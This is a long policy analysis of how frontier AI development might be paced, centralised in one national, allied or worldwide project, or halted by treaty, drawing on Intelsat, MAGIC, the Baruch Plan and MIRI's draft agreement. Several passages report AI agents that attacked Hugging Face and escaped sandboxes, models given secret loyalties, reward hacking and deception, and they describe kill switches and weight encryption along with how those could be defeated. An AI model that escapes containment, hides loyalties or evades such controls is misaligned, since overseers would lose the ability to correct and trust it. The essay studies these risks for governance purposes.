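Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurd. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, the six waits add up to 84 days. This total exceeds Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days until superintelligence because Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during the waits. His more serious criticism is that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days it recommends unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

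Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that responsible companies can get others to adopt good practices, because recruits and customers reward them, and that a company in the lead can do this best. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy also draws competitors into a faster race to superintelligence, while the safety practices they copy are still inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

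Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that is more than a token delay but less than a permanent exit from frontier development. One company would stop work on capabilities, move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. It would give up much less than by quitting permanently, and rivals could see that it was serious. Deciding when to resume would be hard because competitors might slow down only a little, or promise to, and Irving acknowledges that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

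Other critics think pacing serves Anthropic's own interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, and some White House officials had already accused the company of using safety to slow its rivals. Anthropic's voluntary measures are poor evidence for this, since they restrict only Anthropic. The charge has more force against a legal cap on the share of compute each company may spend on research. Under the same cap for everyone, the company with the most compute would keep its advantage, because a smaller rival could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. Regulators could exempt companies well behind the frontier, but a company would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

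## A single centralised project

A developer that slows down risks falling behind one that doesn't. A single project would have no competitor at the frontier, so it could spend as much time on safety as its governors wanted. The governors might be one government, a group of allies, or the members of a worldwide body.

| | National | Allied | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models | The government or its contractors, depending on the contracts | An international organisation in which states and companies hold shares | An international consortium |
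| Who votes | Nobody; the government decides | Member states, roughly in proportion to their shares | Member states, under a rule that nobody has yet proposed |
| Who gets access | Whomever the government chooses | Members, and outsiders that keep to the compute limit | Members share the results, but few people see the research |
| How outsiders are stopped | By law at home; by export controls or force abroad | By loss of chips and AI trade | By a ban on large training runs and control of chips |

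### One government

The best-known national plan is the "Manhattan Project-like program" in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. They asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the project to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill its orders first.

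The commissioners did not say who would own the models or who could use them, and they proposed no ban on other developers. Contracts with several companies would produce a better-funded race rather than a single project, unless the government merged the companies or stopped those it didn't choose. In the original Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and the bombs, and companies worked for it under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar. In an AI version, the government could own the data centres and the model weights while companies supplied the staff.

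The president would then have more control over frontier AI than anyone else, although Congress would control the project's funding. The US government could stop other American developers by law, but it has no legal authority over foreign ones.

### A group of allies

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites, is the most detailed model for an allied project. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue for this model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

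The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union, so it brought in Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

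Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the negotiators first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on later members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of partners holding 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

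MacAskill adapts the model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AI systems, which it would own. Members would need its permission for any training run above 10^27 operations. Other countries that kept to this limit and did not attack members could buy restricted access to the systems, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

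MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan's factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the project's most important supplier would have no part in the founders' decisions.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

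The two-thirds vote may restrain the United States less than it seems to, because companies' shares would carry no votes. Until the 23% was sold, or if companies bought all of it, only the other 77% of shares would carry votes. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the vote, enough to pass a major decision alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty omits. MacAskill evidently intends the American vote to stay at 52%, so a final treaty would have to fix it at that level.

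Timing is a more serious problem. Intelsat's European members accepted a weak position because the United States had promised to renegotiate, and both sides correctly expected American dominance to fade. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT later lost management of the system. MacAskill would also postpone permanent terms, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might be so far ahead that its partners have nothing left to bargain with. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that a country whose dominance is growing would be less willing to trade away its later influence. The allies would do better to secure their protections at the start, while American companies still need Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

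Intelsat also gives little guidance on military uses or on keeping a monopoly. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, but a frontier model that can do almost any intellectual work would have military uses even if its owners did not want them. Intelsat nearly monopolised international satellite communications for over a decade, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from launching a rival system in 1971, and it later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables.

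### One project for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a treaty organisation be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have one very secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Members would ban everyone else, including their own companies, from training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that many developers have since passed. Cloud companies would enforce the limit at first. Members would later have to track chips and restrict their sale to countries outside the treaty, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

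MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody can yet provide such a proof, so MAGIC might in practice halt the development of more capable systems for some time, while research continued.

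Member states would first receive scientific results, such as new medicines, and later a share of the economic gains. Only carefully vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues specify no voting rule, although *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the plan, promises the world "democratic oversight" of the technology. The rule matters because one vote per country would give power to small states, votes weighted by population would favour India and China, and votes weighted by investment would favour the United States.

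People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has shown that many countries can share expensive equipment for decades. Each member state has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. But CERN has never had a monopoly. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider until CERN's overtook it in 2009. No law forbids other laboratories from building a machine like CERN's present one, but they lack one because it costs billions.

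CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A worldwide AI project, by contrast, would have to guard its methods. The stronger versions of "CERN for AI" would also forbid others to develop the technology, which armies and companies badly want, and CERN offers no precedent for such a ban.

### The Baruch Plan

States have only once seriously negotiated over a worldwide monopoly of a dangerous technology, in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. The financier Bernard Baruch had based it on a report by a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

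An international Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. It would have owned and run all plants that could make material for bombs, and it alone could have done research on atomic explosives. National governments could have kept less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee expected common ownership to make cheating easier to spot. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The committee also wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a decisive advantage. MacAskill similarly wants to place his project's data centres in several countries, but half the computing power would be in the United States.

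Baruch proposed to move in stages. Other countries would accept controls first, including a survey of their raw materials. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

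The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about the veto. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator, a demand not found in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Soviet Union refused because it expected America's friends to form a majority in any such body. The commission approved the plan's main proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

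The order of steps was probably harder to resolve than the more prominent dispute over the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. Even after the United States disposed of them, its scientists would have known how to make more. Historians still argue over whether Stalin would have accepted any terms, and whether the United States, which tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch's speech, was serious about its offer.

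A worldwide AI project would face the same difficulty. If Chinese laboratories closed before American companies handed over their models, the United States would keep its lead. If the companies went first, China would gain access to the best American work while its own laboratories stayed open. But unlike in 1946, when only one side had the bomb, both countries now have advanced models, so they could surrender them in matching steps.

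### Would it end the race?

A worldwide project would end the race if its members could find and stop secret competitors, but a Western one would end only the competition among Western companies. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good.

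Merging Western AI companies into a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one organisation can also compete, and a government could limit racing by regulating several companies instead of merging them. A merger would also end some benefits of competition. Competing companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build products that customers trust.

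The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled Western computing power could work faster and build a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might pool its own resources in response, leaving the gap unchanged or even smaller. Parrack's figures give some reason to doubt this, because they imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If both countries pooled everything, America's ninefold advantage in compute would raise its speed advantage from 1.9-fold to about threefold.

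That figure leaves out the drawbacks of merging. A large government project would be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off the project's supply of chips.

The danger of provoking rivals is greatest for a national project whose stated purpose is to win. Such a project is the kind of bid for dominance that Katzke and Futerman argue invites attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. MacAskill thinks some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States went ahead alone.

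An allied project could offer its rivals shares in exchange for giving up frontier training, but MacAskill's terms would give China only about 0.9%. The proposal sets aside 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. If China joined and also bought all 23% of the shares on sale, it would have about 24%, still too few to block a major decision by itself. Chinese leaders would probably see such a project as an American one with foreign investors.

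### Is one project easier to secure?

When five companies each have their own security systems, a thief who breaks into any of them may get a frontier model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and closer help from intelligence agencies. MAGIC would also cut its computers off from the internet, divide researchers into groups that know only part of the work, and forbid them to join similar projects after they leave.

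The Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, kept its secret fairly well from the public and the wartime enemy, but not from the Soviet Union, soon to be America's main rival. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviets before the first test. The project is therefore a poor example of a huge organisation keeping secrets, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that one can.

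Hadshar and Davidson expect a single AI project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, so attacks would be more serious and might come earlier, before its defences were ready. Its security would mostly shut out criminals and small states, but China has the skill and money to keep trying, and a successful theft would yield the combined work of all the Western laboratories. Merging the laboratories would also not reduce some weaknesses, such as the number of employees who could be bribed. A government worried about theft could instead require several companies to meet military standards of security, and help them do it.

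Good security against spies would not be enough to contain the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from sandboxes. Even an isolated project would have to import software and data and send out results.

### Can one project afford to be careful?

A single project with a monopoly would have no competitor to overtake it, which MacAskill regards as one of the main benefits. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. To get a big enough lead, he would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner as a result, which he accepts in return for more control over how it arrives, but this is a bad tradeoff if the project then fails to use its lead.

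A single project might well keep going even when it could afford to stop. If politicians create a project to beat China, they will find it hard to explain why it should stop when it is winning. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the project sped up. By then its managers had new reasons to finish, including the war with Japan. A frontier AI project would have commercial and military customers who could also give it new reasons to continue.

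MAGIC has a clearer duty to stop, because its mandate is to build AI safely rather than quickly. Its governors would still need to notice that something was wrong. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a merger removes people with both the expertise to recognise a competitor's mistakes and a reason to expose them. Employees could still report problems, but under MAGIC's rules they could go to prison for revealing secrets.

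Outsiders other than rival developers can also expose mistakes, as Hugging Face did when it announced the July 2026 intrusion. A secret project could also admit permanent inspectors from several countries, who would see more than competitors do now. But the inspectors might be less able to judge what they saw if nobody outside the project was building comparable systems.

### Five projects or one

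Suppose that five companies are building superintelligence and that each has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, such as permanent loss of control. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%, compared with 3% for a single project. Merging the companies would reduce the risk by about 11 percentage points.

But the merger also makes it easier for somebody to seize power. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the other disaster, a single project is safer only if its monopoly raises the risk of abuse of power by less than about 11 percentage points. If dictatorship would be half as bad, the limit rises to about 22 points.

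The margin is much smaller if the companies are likely to fail for the same reason. They train their models in similar ways, hire one another's staff and copy one another's safety methods. If a method that all of them use stops working above some level of capability, all five will fail together, and so would a single project that used it. In the table, each company's risk is still 3%, but it is split between a shared cause that would make all five fail at once and causes specific to each company.

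| Risk from a shared cause | Chance of disaster with five projects | Chance with one | Margin for abuse of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1% | 3% | 11.1 points |
| 1% | 10.6% | 3% | 7.6 points |
| 2% | 6.9% | 3% | 3.9 points |
| 3% | 3.0% | 3% | None |

Someone who believes that alignment is one hard scientific problem should therefore expect little from a merger, unless the single project takes the time to solve it. There is more reason to expect a benefit if the main fear is careless companies, because carelessness varies between companies.

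The single project and each company need not carry the same 3% risk either. If competition raised each company's independent risk to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%, and the margin over the single project would grow to nearly 20 points. If the companies instead caught one another's mistakes and each company's risk fell to 2%, the chance would be 9.6% and the margin 6.6 points. A single project that trained much larger models might also run a risk above 3%.

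For a Western project, the total risk should also include China's. If five Western companies and one Chinese project each carry a 3% risk, merging the five into one project with the same 3% risk lowers the total from 16.7% to 5.9%. If China responded by racing harder and its project's risk doubled to 6%, the total after the merger would be 8.8%, a reduction of 7.9 percentage points instead of 10.8.

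The calculation also assumes that every company reaches the dangerous stage. If the first one to build superintelligence can stop the others, the total risk is only its own 3%, however many companies compete. In that case, the race would end in a monopoly anyway, and the merger creates it earlier.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to settle whether projects should merge. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, which partly explains why they worry more about concentration of power. Merging projects would not reduce the risk much if each one carries little of it. Barnett and Scher, who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe by default, have a different reason to be unenthusiastic. Cutting the number of projects from five to one hardly helps if the remaining one is nearly certain to fail.

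### If centralisation is coming anyway

Some supporters of a single project think frontier AI development will end up in one project anyway, so it would be better to design a good one now. They expect that training will become too expensive for more than one developer, that the leader in AI self-improvement will outpace all the others, or that governments will take over development for national security.

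Hadshar and Davidson find none of these arguments conclusive. Two developers can both make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can work closely with several contractors, as they do when they buy aircraft. If one developer pulled ahead, a regulator could keep its competitors from falling very far behind by making it sell them the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model.

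That measure would work only if regulators imposed it before the leader grew too powerful to regulate. The main difficulty in controlling a single project is also that it could grow too powerful to regulate.

### Guarding against a seizure of power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, in a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This could happen without anyone planning it. If one organisation supplied the best military advice, the best hackers and most of the economy's labour, governments would come to depend on it.

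A small group could also seize power deliberately, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials that a coup normally needs. Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons why a single project makes this easier. Its leaders can keep the most advanced systems for themselves, because no competitor is selling anything similar. They can more easily give the models a secret loyalty, training them to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. And a project that works closely with the government leaves fewer independent centres of power to resist. The danger may come from a head of state, the project's managers or a few engineers who control training.

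One safeguard is to limit the project to pretraining and safety testing. It could then pass models close to the frontier to private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The rest of society would then have AI almost as good as the project's own, and could use it to detect or resist a plot. The law could also forbid the project to buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians.

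However, widening access by giving companies copies of the weights would create more targets for thieves, and the project would lose some of the security that justified it. Selling access through the project's own servers is safer, but people plotting a coup could cut off that access on the day they act.

Another safeguard is to check the models' loyalties. MacAskill's treaty would bar the project from making its AI loyal to any one country or person. Inspectors would have trouble confirming compliance by testing the finished model, since it might act on a secret loyalty only in a situation the testers never thought to create. Inspectors would need to see the training data, record who changed it, and prevent any small group from altering a training run alone.

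MacAskill also proposes physical controls. Every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the nine founders, and at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States could not simply take a stored model and use it alone.

Both controls could fail. Soldiers who occupied a data centre could try to disable the switch before anyone used it. Encryption protects stored weights, but they have to be decrypted for the model to run, so whoever controls the building might copy them from the chips' memory unless special hardware prevents this. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible. Because half the computing power would be in the United States, the founders would have to install and test these protections before training a model worth seizing.

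Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopolist's market rules and oversight boards are policies that its governors can reverse. Controls held by other countries are harder to reverse, which gives an allied or worldwide project an advantage over a national one. A national project could divide its keys among Congress, the courts and several agencies, but a president who already controlled the army and the project could pressure all of them.

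## A full halt

Every safeguard on a single project has to restrain whoever controls the world's most powerful AI. A halt would avoid this problem because no such system would exist. It would forbid the steps that lead past a fixed limit, mainly very large training runs and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Most current uses of AI could continue. For example, a hospital could keep its scan-reading software, and a company could keep answering customers with an existing chatbot.

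A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might take effect too late, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Drafters therefore tend to limit something they can count, usually the number of operations in a training run, and to set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The four researchers, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

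Article I commits each member not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. A technical body under the council manages the details. Its director-general can change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

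Article IV limits training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10^23 operations |

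Many developers had already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China vetoed it.

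People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. There were already 50 to 100 such models by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many, so no treaty could take them back. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from turning these models into much stronger ones.

Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The country would register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. The threshold is so low because 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, though they would need two years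 to reach 10^24. Many universities and small companies own clusters of this size. The researchers expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

Under Article VI, factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked them, but the council could cap annual production. Under Article VII, inspectors would check that chips are running permitted models and not training new ones.

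Article VIII, probably the most controversial part, restricts research. It covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. Members could not fund, teach or publish work that the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative because, by the estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

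The next four articles cover the supervision of researchers, intelligence gathering, disputes and action against violators. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained below the upper limit to check whether AI is improving despite the ban. Under Article XIV, amendments require the council's consensus, and a review conference takes place every three years. Under Article XV, the agreement lasts indefinitely. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters.

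None of the fifteen articles sets conditions for ending the halt. In the accompanying text, Scher and colleagues suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

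Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt even if the other thought the conditions had been met. The dissatisfied country could only withdraw, and would lose its chips if it did. Requiring consensus makes a hasty end unlikely, but one government could be tempted to prolong the halt for advantages unrelated to safety.

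In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But by August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing about three times as much research labour as its staff. If states stopped large training runs today, data centres full of existing agents could keep looking for better algorithms, and inspectors would have to examine what the agents were working on. The researchers foresaw this and warned that controls on the use of models would be more invasive than controls on training. A halt that began now would therefore need stricter rules than the draft contains.

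### Other proposals to ban superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 operations two years earlier. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits and would lower them as algorithms improved. The treaty is stricter than MIRI's on existing models because it forbids anyone to possess or use a system above the limit. Enforcing that today would take the leading models away from their users and would be impossible for models with published weights.

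An international agency would also study very powerful AI, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would be judging its own readiness. Miotti also helped to write the MAGIC plan for a worldwide monopoly, and his treaty could easily develop into such a monopoly.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much less specific, with no numerical limit, enforcement body or rule about research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it, and its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The lack of detail probably helped it attract signatures, since people who would disagree about every article of a treaty could all support it. Its two conditions for ending the ban, scientific consensus and public support,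 are hard to measure. In September 2026 the institute's president called for something narrower in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), asking every country to license AI companies and halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times MIRI's limit. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear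 rules. Licensing would then replace the pause, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The permanent ban may cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence, and a court might find that today's leading models already qualify. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, which current models have. Unless regulators interpreted such terms narrowly, the ban would remove products that millions of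 people use.

| Proposal | Where the line is | Existing models | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10^24 operations | Forbidden above the line | An international agency shows that it can build superintelligence safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence | Unaffected | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | 10^24 operations, with limits on research | Allowed, with little further training | Conditions still to be negotiated |
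| Sanders–Casar bill (2026), pause | 10^25 operations | The pause applies to development | A new department is staffed and has set rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026), ban | AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks | Forbidden if they meet the definition | Permanent |

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress. It directs the government to seek agreements with other countries, but it would bind only the United States, which is only months ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that even an agreement between the United States and China, if nobody enforced it elsewhere, might last only a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up.

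### The argument for a halt

The case for a halt depends on the claims that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control, that researchers can gain the missing safety knowledge in time, and that a halt can last until they do.

Scher and colleagues cite the failures of current methods to support the claim about control. Developers cannot write a goal into a model's weights or explain why the model made a particular choice. They have not stopped users from bypassing safeguards or models from reward hacking, and both problems are easier than controlling a system more intelligent than its designers.

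Many experts accept this evidence and still put the risk well below half. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and higher for catastrophes in general. Developers might correct each generation of models before building the next, as engineers do with aircraft. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also suggests that known precautions would have helped. But step-by-step correction requires people to survive each mistake and notice it, and OpenAI noticed this one only after its agents had broken into another company. Even so, the word "probably" is hard to defend. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators in other industries guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason to do a great deal about the risk, but whether it justifies a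 halt depends on how quickly a halt would reduce the risk.

A halt reduces the risk only if safety research progresses in the meantime, and many researchers doubt that it would without frontier models. Some problems appear only in capable systems, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. A halt today could likewise leave researchers unable to study the systems that matter most.

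The objection that a halt would hold back safety research is strong, but weaker than it was in 2023. Researchers barely understand today's models, which can already deceive, cooperate and break into computers, so there is enough to study for years. But a method that works on every existing model may fail on a much more capable one, and the only direct test is to build that model. Alignment researchers also often test an idea by training a large model further, but MIRI's draft limits such training to 10^23 operations. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so the research ban could cover them. The exemption for safety evaluations would have to be generous, and either superpower could veto it.

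AI agents might do the alignment research instead. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this. The first AI systems that can do this work may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, more capable ones would be more dangerous, and people would have to trust research by systems whose motives they could not check. This is a good argument against building stronger AI to solve the problem, but it does not rule out using existing agents under close supervision.

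A halt would also make safety research harder to fund. Frontier companies now pay for much of it because they want to sell the next model. If they could not build one, governments would have to fund the researchers and supply the computing power, perhaps for decades. None of the four proposals commits any government to a budget for this.

The claim that a halt can last is the most doubtful of the three. Secret research could gradually reduce the number of chips that a forbidden model requires, and a single discovery could do so suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A twenty-year halt would also have to survive five American presidential elections. The researchers concede that leaders might have to choose between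 the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Frontier research depends on few people, which favours a long halt. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most of them would obey the law, and a field that nobody may fund or publish in would attract few students. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is more stable when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither side is confident of winning a race. But if research during the halt made the route to superintelligence clearer, the temptation to break the agreement could grow.

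If alignment is harder, a halt has to last longer and is less likely to last long enough. People who consider alignment extremely difficult therefore have the most reason to want a halt, but also the most reason to doubt that it will succeed. They can still consistently support one, because even a halt that collapsed after ten years would postpone the disaster they expect.

Even a successful halt would give governments new powers over data centres and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is distant, the surveillance would do harm for little benefit.

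### Overhang

A halt could be dangerous when it ends. If it stops large training runs but not chip production or algorithm research, chips and algorithms will keep improving while nobody is allowed to combine them in a large run. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. The first large training run after the halt could then produce a model far more capable than any that people had experience controlling.

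Suppose that each year during a halt, the stock of AI chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. After five years, there would be 32 times as many chips (2^5) and algorithms would be 243 times as efficient (3^5), allowing a training run about 7,800 times as powerful (32 × 243). If states also restrict chips and research, so that the stock grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, the training run would be only about 4 times as powerful.

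| Length of halt | Growth in training power if only training stops | Growth if states also restrict chips and research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 36-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 5 years | 7,800-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 years | 60 million-fold | 16-fold |

These rates are illustrations, apart from the threefold improvement in algorithms, and the figures in the middle column are probably too high. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models, although they would still need many to run existing ones. Researchers usually confirm that a new algorithm works by testing it in large experiments, so banning those experiments would slow their progress.

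Without a halt, developers might reach the same level of training power just as soon, but they would build a series of intermediate models along the way and could learn from the failures of each. The overhang makes a halt worse than no halt only if the harm from losing those lessons outweighs the benefit of the extra years of safety research.

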